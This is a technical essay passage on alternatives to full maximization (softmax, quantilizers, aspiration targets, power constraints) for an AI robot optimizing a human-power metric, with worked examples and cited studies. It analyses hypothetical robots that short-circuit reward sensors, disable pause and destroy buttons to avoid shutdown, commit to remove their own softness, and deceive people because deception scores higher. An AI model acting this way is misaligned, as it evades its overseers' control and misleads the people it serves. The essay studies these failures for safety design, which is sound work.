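An example shows what designers would need to know to strike the balance. Suppose the robot has 10,000 good actions with the same score. It also has a million disastrous actions that it correctly scores 10 bits lower, and one disastrous action that it overrates. The designers want the chance of a recognized disaster and the chance of the overrated one each to be no more than about 1%:

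- To keep the recognized disasters rare enough, β must be at least 1.3.
- If the overrated action scores 2 bits above the good ones, β can be at most 3.3, so there is a range of suitable values.
- If it scores 5 bits above them, the range shrinks to a single value, about 1.3.
- If it scores more than 5 bits above them, no value of β meets both limits.

The problem is harder when the choice repeats. If the robot faces it 1,000 times, any β high enough to make the recognized disasters negligible gives the overrated action a chance of at least 1 in 10,000 each time. The robot's chance of taking that action at least once is then about 10% or more.

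The designers would therefore need to know roughly how many actions the robot has, how it divides behaviour into actions, how far apart the scores are, how often it will choose and which mistakes people could reverse. They would also need the values of the other parameters and the size of the population, because both change the effect of a given β. They could work out most of this from the world model. The size of the errors among the best-scoring actions would be the hardest to estimate, because the world model produces the scores and contains no information about what it leaves out.

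They could try to find a suitable value by experiment, raising β gradually while independent observers measured how much power people really had, and stopping when it no longer rose. Gao and colleagues could locate such a turning point in language models because they had a second reward model to use as the ground truth. No one has an equivalent for human power, and observers would detect a loss only in the aspects of power they thought to measure.

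Demski and Garrabrant give a related warning about quantilizers. Turning up the parameter that controls how selective a quantilizer is seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning. The same could happen with β, because each increase raises the average score as long as the scores themselves stay fixed. Lowering β is not reliably safe either, since a robot that expects to do harm later has less reason to avoid doing harm now.

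## Quantilizers, aspirations and constraints

Softmax is one way to avoid full maximization. A robot could instead choose at random from the best part of some trusted range of behaviour, aim for a set level of the metric, or require every action to meet a condition on the metric. Each of these rules requires some other input from the designers in place of a value of β.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reproduces her motivating example, a system tasked with making money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether the system causes a crash.

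A quantilizer needs a baseline distribution p₀, a score for ranking the actions and a fraction q. It starts with the highest-scoring action and goes down the ranking until the baseline probabilities add up to q. It then draws one action from this top part. Each action a in it has probability p₀(a)/q, except the one at the cut-off, which gets whatever probability remains. At q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the baseline. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that the baseline ever takes.

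Here is an example with q = 10%, in which one plan has a cost that the score does not record:

| Plan | Score | Baseline | Quantilizer | Hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 bits | 4% | 40% | 5 bits |
| B | 6 | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| C | 3 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| D | 1 | 36% | 0% | 0 |

After the hidden cost, the baseline averages 2.6 bits, full maximization gets 4 and the quantilizer averages 5.2.

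Taylor's guarantee holds for any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative. The quantilizer's probability for an action, Q(a), is at most p₀(a)/q, so

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ (p₀(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ p₀(a) · c(a)

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times the baseline's. In the table, the baseline's expected cost is 0.2 bits (4% of 5 bits) and the quantilizer's is 2 bits, exactly ten times as much. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is or which plans have it.

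The guarantee doesn't mean that the quantilizer does better than its baseline. If plan A's hidden cost were 25 bits, the baseline would average 1.8 bits and the quantilizer −2.8. (Full maximization would get −16.)

Taylor also proved that no other rule has a better guarantee in this setting, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey 2019) restates the proof. Suppose a rule makes some action r times as likely as the baseline does, and no action more than r times as likely. If all the hidden harm comes from that action, the rule's expected harm is r times the baseline's, which is also the worst that a quantilizer with q = 1/r can do. No rule with the same limit of r has a higher average score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer raises the highest-scoring actions to r times their baseline probability first. A rule that takes actions the baseline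 never takes has no guarantee.

The essay *When to use quantilization* points out that this rules out many common mixtures of optimization and imitation. A system that maximizes a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human demonstrations tends to settle on a single action. If the possible actions form a continuum, each one has a baseline probability of zero, so the hidden harm can be arbitrarily large.

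### Choosing q

A smaller q raises the average score but also raises the limit on the hidden cost. If the baseline's average hidden cost is k, the guaranteed result is the quantilizer's average score minus k/q. Suppose plans become half as common with each extra bit of score. The best choices are then:

| Baseline's hidden cost, k | Best q | Guaranteed average | Baseline's average |
|---|---|---|---|
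| 0.01 bits | 0.7% | 7.2 bits | 1.4 bits |
| 0.1 | 7% | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.53 | 0.44 |

If k is above 1.44 bits, the best q is 100%, and the robot should imitate the baseline. If q is set too low, the hidden harm can outweigh the gain in score. For example, with k at 0.01 bits and q at 0.01%, the average score would rise to 14.7 bits, but the hidden harm could reach 100 bits.

Designers who use a quantilizer must therefore still estimate an unknown quantity, k, but k is an average over ordinary behaviour, which people can observe to some extent. To choose β, they would have to estimate the errors among the highest-scoring actions, which the robot may never have tried.

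### The overrated plan again

In the earlier example of a million equally good plans, one of them overrated by 10 bits, a quantilizer with a uniform baseline and q = 1% picks the overrated plan once in 10,000 draws on average. The size of the error makes no difference, because the quantilizer uses only the ranking. Softmax, however, can make an action up to 2^(βR) times as likely as its baseline does, where R is the range of the scores, so the limit grows exponentially with the range. At β = 2, softmax picks the overrated plan about half the time.

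The difference is larger still if 1,000 of the other plans really are 4 bits better than the rest. Softmax gains 0.45 bits with the best possible β. A quantilizer with q = 0.1% gains almost the full 4 bits, because it draws from the top 1,000 plans, which are the overrated one and 999 of the better ones. At q = 1% it gains only 0.4 bits, because nine-tenths of the top 10,000 plans are ordinary. To choose q, the designers need a rough idea of how common good plans are, but they don't need to know how large the errors are.

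Quantilizers also need bad plans to be rare. If 2,000 plans are overrated by 10 bits, perhaps because they are variants of the same trick, a quantilizer with q = 0.1% always picks one of them.

Softmax also has a cap if the designers limit the range of scores. At β = 5, a range of 1.33 bits means that no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the baseline, which is the same cap as a quantilizer has at q = 1%. The variant of softmax that first divides the scores by the gap between the best and the worst always has a cap of e^β, or 148 at β = 5. It would choose the single overrated plan only 0.015% of the time. But that plan also widens the gap, which shrinks the differences between the other plans' scores, so the rule would gain just 0.03 bits from the 1,000 better plans.

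### Quantilizing with corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a learning agent that sees a wrong reward in some states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The paper proves that, without any assumption about which rewards are wrong, no agent can have a worst-case loss less than half that of the worst possible agent.

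They then assume that only a few states are corrupt, that many states are good, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. An agent that maximizes the observed reward can still miss nearly all of the true reward, because the state with the highest observed reward may be corrupt. An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can fail just as badly, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

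Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. If a share f of all states is corrupt, and at least a share 1 − δ of states passes the threshold, the chance of picking a corrupt state is at most f/(1 − δ). The average true reward is therefore at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This guarantee is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94 of a possible 1. If one in four is corrupt, the guarantee falls to 0.25.

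Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which softmax fails. One action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and all the others lead to a corrupt state that appears to give 1 but actually gives 0. With many actions, a softmax agent spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state, no matter how soft it is. Their quantilizer picks each state half the time because it draws from a list of states. A quantilizer with a uniform baseline over *actions* would fail just as badly as softmax, because its top-ranked actions would all lead to the corrupt state. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the cap in this example.

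They tested the agents on a small grid with one corrupt tile and one, two or four goal tiles. The corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Each goal tile had a true reward of 0.9, and an empty tile 0.1. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps:

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
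| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizer did much better on average, but its results varied widely from run to run because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile stays there. The formula for the best threshold gives δ = 0.8 on this grid. That value did best with four goal tiles. It did hardly better than softmax when there was only one goal tile, where good states were too rare for the theorem to apply. The experiment tested softmax at only one setting.

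An agent can rarely stay in one good state in practice, so Everitt and colleagues also define a general version that chooses among whole policies. This agent looks for policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states, because high-scoring policies drawn at random may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues consider this version too demanding to build, and its guarantee is weak when the agent has to spend much of its time travelling. For a power metric, the corresponding task would be to find plans that don't all depend on the same questionable assumption.

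### When quantilizing has no advantage

Taylor's bound assumes the score omits no benefits. Carey extends it to cases where the score omits benefits of up to c per action, which lowers the guarantee by a further c · (1 − q)/q. At q = 1% and c = 0.1 bits, this further reduction is 9.9 bits.

The loss is so large because hidden benefits can mask a rare hidden harm. Suppose 99% of the baseline's actions have a hidden benefit of 0.1 bits and the other 1% have a hidden harm of 9.9 bits. The baseline's average hidden effect is zero, so it looks harmless. If the harmful actions happen to score highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% always takes one of them. A baseline of human conduct could well have this form, because people constantly support one another's independence in small ways that no metric records.

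Carey proves that if hidden benefits have no upper limit but hidden costs do, either full maximization or imitation has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If hidden costs have no upper limit either, only imitation has any guarantee.

*When to use quantilization* treats this last case as the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous system, whose actions could have enormous good or bad effects far in the future. It considers Taylor's assumptions more plausible for narrower tasks in which doing slightly better than a person is enough. A system that manages the long-term power of a whole population is close to the general case. In Heitzig and Potham's theory, the world is finite, so hidden benefits and costs are also finite. A quantilizer would therefore keep some guarantee, but with a large c that guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

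Carey also compared three kinds of agent on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. A car had to reach the top of a hill, but its score rewarded being far to the right. A hopping robot had to move forward, but its score rewarded leaning forward. In a pinball game, the player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations, the imitators learned from all of them, and the maximizers maximized the flawed score.

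The maximizers exploited the flaw in all three tasks and got worse true results than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball should have been the best case for quantilizers, because it was the only task in which the score left out nothing good.

One possible reason is a shortage of data. The top 1% of the 380 pinball demonstrations contained only about four games, compared with about 38 runs in the hopping task. As q shrinks, a quantilizer that has to learn its baseline from examples has fewer to learn from, and its guarantee also weakens.

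### A baseline for managing human power

Heitzig and Potham do not discuss quantilizers, but a quantilizer could rank actions by their metric. It would violate their requirement that a higher score always bring a higher probability, because it treats all actions above the cut-off alike. Multiplying all scores by a common factor would still leave the probabilities unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same.

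With a good baseline, a quantilizer would protect people in cases where softmax does not. In the example of the voters who gain measured power when the robot cancels their election, a soft robot with β = 5 prefers cancelling by 25 to 1. If only one in 10,000 of the baseline's plans cancels an election, a quantilizer with q = 1% cancels it at most 1% of the time, however high cancelling scores on the metric. In a population of eight billion, taking away one person's choices barely changes an action's probability under softmax. A quantilizer would take away that person's choices at most 1/q times as often as its baseline does, whatever the size of the population.

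All this protection comes from the baseline, which is hard to choose. A uniform distribution over possible actions is not a trusted baseline, because nobody has reason to think that a random action by a powerful system is safe.

Human conduct is the obvious candidate for the base distribution. People in power have left a long record of their behavior, but it includes a good deal of domination. Suppose one official decision in 500 strips someone of an important choice for other people's convenience. A quantilizer with q = 1% could make such decisions up to 20% of the time. Ranking by the metric would exclude the decisions whose harm it measures, but the others may rank highly. The designers could remove the worst conduct from the record, but that would require knowing which kinds of harm the metric misses, and they don't know this.

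Scale is another difficulty, because conduct that is safe in one person may not be safe in a system that serves everyone. The bound refers to the harm done when the *robot* acts as the baseline does, which can differ from the harm done when people act that way. A loan officer with an odd prejudice does limited harm, because applicants can go to another bank. If one system makes all the loan decisions, the same prejudice shuts them out everywhere.

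The robot may also have options that no person has ever had, such as negotiating with a million people at once. A baseline of human conduct gives these options zero probability, so the quantilizer never takes them. This is safe, but it removes much of the reason for building an advanced system. If the designers instead assign these options a nonzero probability, the bound still holds mathematically, but the baseline then depends partly on the designers' guess about what is safe.

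In practice, a language model trained to predict human writing could supply the baseline. The robot could sample 1,000 plans from it and choose at random among the ten with the highest scores, which approximates q = 1%. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether this achieves much, because a quantilizer that is more powerful than the underlying model is also more dangerous, and the sampling takes a lot of computation for the advantage it brings. The guarantee partly supports this, since a smaller q raises both the score and the limit on hidden costs, but the two need not rise at the same rate. When the baseline's hidden cost was 0.01 bits in the example above, quantilizing raised the guaranteed result from 1.4 bits to 7.2.

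### Many steps

Taylor's bound covers a single draw. If a robot quantilizes each step separately, a sequence of T steps can become up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the baseline. Suppose a robot with q = 10% can take over one more decision from people at each of ten steps. The baseline does this 10% of the time at each step, so it takes over all ten decisions in about one in ten billion runs. If taking over a decision always scores slightly higher than leaving it with people, the robot takes over all ten every time.

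The multiplication matters when the harm comes from a combination of steps. If each bad step does separate damage and doesn't change what happens later, the expected total harm is still at most 1/q times the baseline's. Gradual loss of control, one of Heitzig and Potham's main worries, comes from such a combination.

The robot could instead draw a whole policy at the start and keep to it. The factor of 1/q then applies to the entire history, but the possible gain is much smaller. Suppose the total score is the sum of 1,000 independent, normally distributed step scores. At q = 1%, quantilizing the whole policy raises the total by about 84 standard deviations of a single step, compared with about 2,665 when quantilizing every step.

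### Aiming for a level instead of a maximum

Heitzig worked on another alternative to maximization before the papers on power. In *Non-maximizing Policies that Fulfill Multi-criterion Aspirations in Expectation* (2024), he, Simon Dima, Simon Fischer and Joss Oliver describe a system that tries to reach a given target, called an aspiration. Like the theory of human power, their theory assumes a finite world without cycles.

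With a single metric, such an algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Working backwards from the end, the system calculates the lowest and the highest expected total it could achieve after each action in each state.
2. It receives a target between the lowest and highest totals possible at the start.
3. It chooses an action whose range contains the target, or mixes two actions at random so that their average meets it.
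4. When it sees which state follows, it sets a new target at the same relative position within that state's range.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state with a range of 0 to 4 or to one with a range of 2 to 8. The average range is 1 to 6. A target of 3.5 lies halfway along it, so the new target is halfway along the range of whichever state results, which is 2 in the first and 5 in the second. These average 3.5, the original target. Because this holds at every step, the expected total equals the target exactly, provided the world model is correct. The published algorithm handles several metrics at once, with a convex region of acceptable values as the target.

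A system can usually meet a target in many ways, so it can choose among them using other safety criteria, such as a preference for small changes or predictable results. A maximizer has almost no such choice, because it must take the top-scoring action.

The overrated plan shows why the extra criteria matter. Suppose again that 1,000 plans are 4 bits better than the ordinary ones and one ordinary plan appears 10 bits better. For a target of 4 bits, the robot can take one of the better plans. It can also take the overrated plan 40% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, which gives the same expected score. A preference for predictable results would rule out this mixture. If the target is slightly higher than the better plans can reach, however, the robot has to exploit the error. For a target of 5 bits, it has to take the overrated plan at least one time in six.

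A modest target also leaves room for things the metric misses, but it does not protect them. In the example where the robot has 14 units to spend, it needs only seven to reach a target of 3 bits of measured power. If it spends the other seven on unmeasured options, the person has 6 bits in total, the best possible result. But the robot meets its target equally well if it wastes them.

Setting a target for human power would require deciding how much power is enough. If everyone has equal power and ξ = 1, present aggregate power P equals each person's power minus log₂ N, where N is the number of people. If the population doubles, each person needs one more bit of power to keep P the same. A fixed target would therefore become harder to meet with every birth, and a robot might discourage births to meet it.

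With an exact target, the robot would have to hold people back if they were on course to exceed it through their own efforts. The designers could avoid this by accepting any value above a minimum, but they would then need another rule for choosing among the many actions that qualify.

The algorithm also does not directly fit Heitzig and Potham's metric, because it assumes that each state contributes a fixed amount to the total. In their theory, a person's present power depends on what the robot will do later, which in turn depends on the target it will be pursuing by then. The designers could treat the current target as part of the state of the world, but the simple calculation of ranges would no longer be enough.

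### Power as a constraint

Heitzig and Potham mention another use for their metric in 2026. The robot could pursue some other aim and use human power to decide which actions it may take. In one version, an action is permissible if it leaves expected long-term power no worse than it would be if today's level continued for ever. At ρ = 1, the condition is

D(a) ≤ 2^(−ηP) / (1 − γ_r)

Here D(a) is the expected penalty after the action, P is today's aggregate power and γ_r is the robot's discount factor.

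Suppose one person has 3 bits, with γ_r = 0.99 and ξ and η set to 1. The penalty per step is ⅛, so the limit is 12.5:

| What follows the action | Expected penalty | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 bits for ever | 12.5 | Yes |
| 2 bits for 10 steps, then 4 bits for ever | 8.0 | Yes |
| 3 bits for 100 steps, then 2 bits for ever | 17.1 | No |
| 4 bits for 270 steps, then no choice for ever | 12.47 | Yes |

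In the last row, alarmingly, one extra bit for 270 steps makes up for the permanent loss of all choice afterwards, because the discount factor gives those later steps so little weight. A discount factor closer to 1 would only postpone the point at which this trade becomes acceptable.

The limit depends on current power, so it changes when that power changes. In the second row, the robot may reduce the person to 2 bits because it expects to raise them to 4 later. But once they have 2 bits, the limit is 25, and the robot may leave them there for ever. Heitzig and Potham also mention a fixed comparison, under which long-term power must not fall below its starting value. That would stop the decline, but it would be harder to satisfy after a setback.

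They warn that such constraints may leave the robot with no permissible action. If illness is about to reduce the person from 3 bits to 2 whatever the robot does, even the most helpful action has a penalty of 25 and fails the test, as does doing nothing. Births can have the same effect because, at ξ = 1, a population that grows by 1% per step needs an extra 0.014 bits per person at each step to keep P constant.

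The designers would therefore need a fallback. The robot could take the action that comes closest to qualifying, but that would mean fully maximizing the metric in emergencies, when the world model may be least reliable. Switching to a soft choice or a trusted baseline would limit that risk.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that when several actions are permissible, the robot could choose among them to assist its current principal, the person it works for. It could learn what this person wants, as in an assistance game. The robot would then have no reason to go to extremes to raise the metric by a last tenth of a bit.

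But the robot would then optimize for its principal's goals instead of the metric. It would look for the action that best serves the principal among those that pass, including any that pass only because the metric misses their harm. The condition also protects only aggregate power, so one person's gain can offset another's loss. If Ann and Ben have 2 bits each and the robot raises its principal Ann to 10, Ben can lose almost a whole bit before present aggregate power falls.

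### The four rules compared

| Rule | Input needed | Guarantee | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft maximization | Scores, a list of n actions, β | Average score within log₂(n)/β bits of the best | A large enough error can dominate the choice |
| Quantilizer | A ranking, a trusted baseline, q | Expected hidden cost at most 1/q times the baseline's | A poor baseline, or a bound that multiplies over many steps |
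| Aspiration | A target and the feasible range in each state | Expected total equals the target, if the world model is correct | A target that the robot can meet only by exploiting errors |
| Permissibility constraint | Scores, today's power, a second objective | Expected long-term power no worse than today's level held constant, as the metric measures it | No permissible action, or harm that the metric misses |

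Of the four, only the quantilizer limits harm that the metric does not record, and only as far as its baseline deserves trust.

Designers could combine quantilization with the constraint. Suppose the robot draws actions from a trusted baseline and rejects any that are not permissible. If 30% of the baseline passes, each permissible action becomes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected hidden cost is at most about 3.3 times the baseline's. If the robot ranks actions by the same expected penalty that the constraint uses, this is a quantilizer whose q is the share of the baseline that passes. If that share fell to one in 1,000, the robot could still find something permissible to do, but the limit on expected hidden cost would rise to 1,000 times the baseline's. Such a fall would be a signal for people to step in.

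## Which predicted behaviours survive softening

Heitzig and Potham predict that their robot would make binding commitments, ask people to confirm their commands, let them pause it and usually stop them from destroying it. The proofs about commitments and about the pause and destroy buttons assume that β is infinite, so they apply to a fully maximizing robot. The result on confirmation is only about what the robot will "likely" do, because it identifies the highest-scoring option and a softly maximizing robot may choose another. Several other predictions in the 2026 paper, such as following social norms, are hypotheses without formal analysis.

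A predicted behaviour survives softening if it scores well above the alternatives and the alternatives are few. Unless noted, the examples below use β = 5, ζ = 2 and ξ = η = ρ = 1.

### Commitments

The 2026 proposition concerns a robot that helps one perfectly rational person and can commit at the start to any fixed plan. The person thinks the robot might do anything it has not ruled out. At infinite β, the robot does best to commit to the plan it would have followed anyway. Its behaviour stays the same, but the person now knows what the robot will do and can plan accordingly.

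An example in the supplement to the first paper shows how much this can matter. A person wants the robot to do either task A or task B. The robot can do one of them immediately, which leaves the person no choice and gives 0 bits. It can wait for the person to press one of two unlabelled buttons, which gives −1 bit because the person can only guess. Or it can first commit to what each button will do, which gives 1 bit.

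The robot can assign the tasks to the buttons in two equally good ways. If it counts only the person's power right after its choice, it commits to one of them 97% of the time, or 92% if the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time. This behaviour survives softening because the commitment doubles the number of goals the person can attain.

However, a robot could also use a commitment to remove its own softness at the first opportunity. Suppose it will later face the choice described earlier, in which a soft robot takes the best of 1,024 actions only 18% of the time. Without a commitment, the expected penalty would be 2.6 times as high as necessary. If the robot can now either bind itself to the best action or stay uncommitted, it is 120 times as likely to bind itself as not to.

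The result is different if the world model includes a separate commitment for each of the 1,024 actions. The choice among commitments is then as random as the choice among actions, and the best one is again chosen with a probability of about 18%. Designers who rely on softness would therefore have to rule out any commitment to maximize from then on, the kind recommended in the proposition.

### Asking for confirmation

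In Heitzig and Potham's model of confirmation, a person wants A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time the robot asks. The robot acts once it has received the same answer k times in a row: the original command and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers differ, it starts again. The person's capability for either goal is

C = γ_h^k (1 − ε)^k / (1 − γ_h^k (1 − (1 − ε)^k − ε^k))

More confirmations prevent more mistakes but take more time. With γ_h = 0.99 and ε = 10%, C is 0.891 without confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two, so a fully maximizing robot asks for one. The 2025 version recommended two because it did not discount the time spent on the first round.

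A robot that softly maximizes human power still usually asks for confirmation, but it mostly stops choosing carefully how many times to ask. When it can ask for zero to nine confirmations, it asks for at least one 91% of the time, but for exactly one only 19% of the time. On average it asks for about three. Extra confirmations reduce measured power only slowly, and even with five the person has at least as much measured power as with none.

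These figures assume the robot cares only about the person's present power. A robot that looks further ahead would ask more often, because the person keeps the choice open while the robot waits.

### Pause and destroy buttons

The robot in the next example decides whether a person has a working pause button, both a pause and a destroy button, or neither. The person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. A working pause button adds one goal, and the two buttons together add two. At each step, if the relevant button works, the person pauses the robot with probability p and permanently destroys it with probability q.

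With ξη = 1, the penalty at each step is 1 divided by the number of goals the person can attain. The 2026 formulas then give these expected penalties, where γ is the robot's discount factor:

- neither button: (1/100) / (1 − γ)
- pause only: [(1 − γp)/101 + γp/91] / (1 − γ)
- both buttons: [(1 − γp)/102 + γp/92 + γq · (1/90)/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ(1 − q))

The last term in the third formula's numerator is the penalty for permanently losing the robot. With γ = 0.99 and p = q = 1%, the results are:

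| Working buttons | Expected penalty | Score | Full maximization | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.000 | 0 bits | 0% | 35% |
| Pause only | 0.991 | 0.013 | 100% | 37% |
| Both | 1.046 | −0.065 | 0% | 28% |

A fully maximizing robot lets the person pause it but not destroy it, as predicted. The soft robot is only slightly more likely to do this than to disable both buttons. β would have to be about 260 to make the odds 10 to 1.

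The table also treats the decision as final. This is harmless in the proof, where β is infinite, because an option that is best once remains best. A soft robot that decides again at every step favours one option even less, since each decision affects only the next step. It chooses each option about a third of the time, so the destroy button works about that often. The person has a 96% chance of destroying the robot within 1,000 steps.

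The robot isn't doing this out of deference to people who want to be able to shut it down, though they might welcome it. It also disables the pause button a third of the time.

The case for the pause button depends on pauses being short. In the formulas, the person wants the robot paused with probability 1% at each step, regardless of what they wanted at the previous step, so a pause lasts about one step. If pauses lasted 100 steps on average, the penalty with only a pause button would rise to 1.026, and a fully maximizing robot would disable both buttons.

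The robot would also disable both buttons if the person were too dependent on it. Under the 2026 formulas, with short pauses, it would do so if the person could attain fewer than about 49 goals without it. In the supplement to the first paper, this limit is about 1 goal for the same settings.

There is also a problem with the units. The 2026 proof labels the person's power as bits, but its formulas use the numbers as counts of goals, as the 2025 version did. In the 2026 set-up, the person can combine any other goal with either position of the pause button, which doubles the number of goals and so adds 1 bit. Both buttons together add 2 bits. If the formulas are corrected to match, the choice at β = 5 depends heavily on what the figures 100 and 90 mean:

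| Power with and without the robot | Buttons add | Neither | Pause only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 90 goals | 1 or 2 goals | 35% | 37% | 28% |
| 100 and 90 goals | 1 or 2 bits | 2.5% | 80% | 17.5% |
| 100 and 90 bits | 1 or 2 bits | 99.98% | 0.02% | almost 0% |

In the last row, losing the robot's help divides the number of attainable goals by 1,024, so the robot protects itself even from brief pauses. In the middle row, the prediction survives softening fairly well if the choice is final. If the robot makes a new decision at every step, its choice is again almost even.

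### Means of self-harm

Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot will withhold the means of serious self-harm unless the person is very unlikely to use them. In their example, the robot decides whether to give a person who can attain 100 goals a pill that causes a permanent coma. In this version, having the pill adds half a goal, and a person in a coma can attain only one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fully maximizing robot provides the pill only if the person would take it less than about once in two million steps.

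Suppose a person who has the pill has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking it at each step. If the robot decides once and for all at β = 5, it provides the pill about 3% of the time. But if it decides again at every step, the person has the pill 49% of the time, because one more step with the pill adds very little risk. Over 10,000 steps, these repeated decisions lead to about a 39% chance of a coma.

### Misleading people about one another

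Some predicted behaviours are undesirable, and the metric itself rewards them. One example in the supplement to the first paper involves two people who each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each has a single goal, and their chances of attaining it are:

| Choices | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1/3 | 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 1 | 1/3 |
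| Both defect | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each person does best to choose the opposite of what they expect from the other. The robot can set what each person expects. If it makes both expect defection, both cooperate, so both beliefs are false. If it makes one expect cooperation and the other defection, both beliefs are true, but one person has only a one-in-three chance.

The total penalty is 3.6 if the robot misleads both people into cooperating and 10 if their beliefs are true. Deception scores 1.5 bits higher, so a soft robot with β = 5 chooses it 99% of the time. Even at β = 1, the robot chooses it 57% of the time.

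The 2026 theory weakens this result, because in it everyone always attains at least one goal. If each person has one goal that they always attain in addition to the original one, the penalties are 1.28 and 1.4, and the lead shrinks to 0.13 bits. At β = 5, the robot misleads both people into cooperating 42% of the time and gives them true beliefs 53% of the time. True beliefs are more common only because the robot has two ways to produce them, each less likely than the deception.

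Heitzig and Potham suggest that the greater total benefit might justify the deception. As a remedy, they also suggest penalizing the robot for differences between what people believe about one another and how they actually behave. This penalty would lower the score of deception, whereas a lower β only makes the robot deceive less consistently.

### Dividing resources

The robot usually divides resources equally between two people in the same position, because the metric gives more weight to the less powerful, unless a larger share brings disproportionately more power. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, m units of a resource give a person m² bits of power, and there is one unit to divide. An equal split gives each person a quarter of a bit, for a total penalty of 1.68. Giving everything to one person leaves them with 1 bit and the other with none, for a total penalty of 1.5, so a fully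 maximizing robot chooses this division.

If a soft robot can divide the unit in steps of one-tenth, it gives everything to one person 25% of the time and splits the unit equally 7% of the time. A random choice would produce these outcomes 18% and 9% of the time. The soft robot's behaviour is more varied than a full maximizer's, but it still leans towards concentration.

Changing the metric or the amount to be divided has a clearer effect. With two units instead of one, an equal split scores best because it gives each person 1 bit. With one unit, raising ξ from 1 to 4 also makes an equal split best. Heitzig and Potham also studied a more detailed model, in which people use the resource to pay others to make particular choices, and the robot again prefers an equal split. Concentration is therefore possible, but it depends on special circumstances.

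### The robot's own power

The metric measures people's power but not the robot's. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings. If people understand only some of the findings, the robot may gain more power than they do. Heitzig and Potham question whether this is a problem as long as people also become more powerful.

Softness does not correct this imbalance. Two plans that leave people equally powerful have the same probability at every β, even if one also makes the robot far more powerful. If that plan helps people slightly more, the robot slightly prefers it. Softness discourages extra power only where that power could lead to harmful mistakes, as with the destructive switches in the earlier box example.

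Heitzig and Potham suggest that designers could address a related problem, people's dependence on the robot, by having its calculations include a small chance at each step that it will break down or become corrupted and start to reduce human power. Plans that left people dependent on the robot, or gave it dangerous capabilities, would then score worse.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the tendency to seek power extends well beyond maximizers. Earlier work by Turner and others had proved that, in certain environments, optimal behaviour for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. The 2022 paper replaces optimality with a weaker condition, called retargetability.

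Suppose a decision rule chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, based on settings such as the utility of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from A to B if any setting that favours A can be rearranged to favour B. If n distinct rearrangements do this for every setting that favours A, then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. When B contains the outcomes that require power, most settings lead the rule to seek power.

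They illustrate this with the video game *Pac-Man*. A character can die immediately, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a maximizer survives in four of the six possible orders, because two of the three outcomes require survival.

A softmax rule over outcomes gives the same average. Across the six orders, each outcome is equally often the best, the middle and the worst, so the rule picks each one a third of the time on average. The character therefore survives with an average probability of ⅔ at every β. Softness only changes how survival varies between orders. Under full maximization the character always survives in four orders and never in the other two, while under random choice it survives with probability ⅔ in all six.

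Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utility of outcomes, including softmax. It does not cover a rule that ignores its settings and always picks an outcome in A. A quantilizer whose baseline never seeks power can also avoid the tendency to seek power.

How the theorem applies depends on whether the rule chooses whole plans or single actions. Picking a random destination and driving there is different from turning the steering wheel at random. Heitzig and Potham's robot uses softmax to choose each action, so at a low β it may wander without completing plans either to gain power or to help people.

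Turner and Tadepalli make a similar point about *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which players explore rooms and collect items. A weak learning algorithm called DQN cannot find its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards makes it leave. A better algorithm can reach other rooms, and many choices of rewards make it do so. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable.

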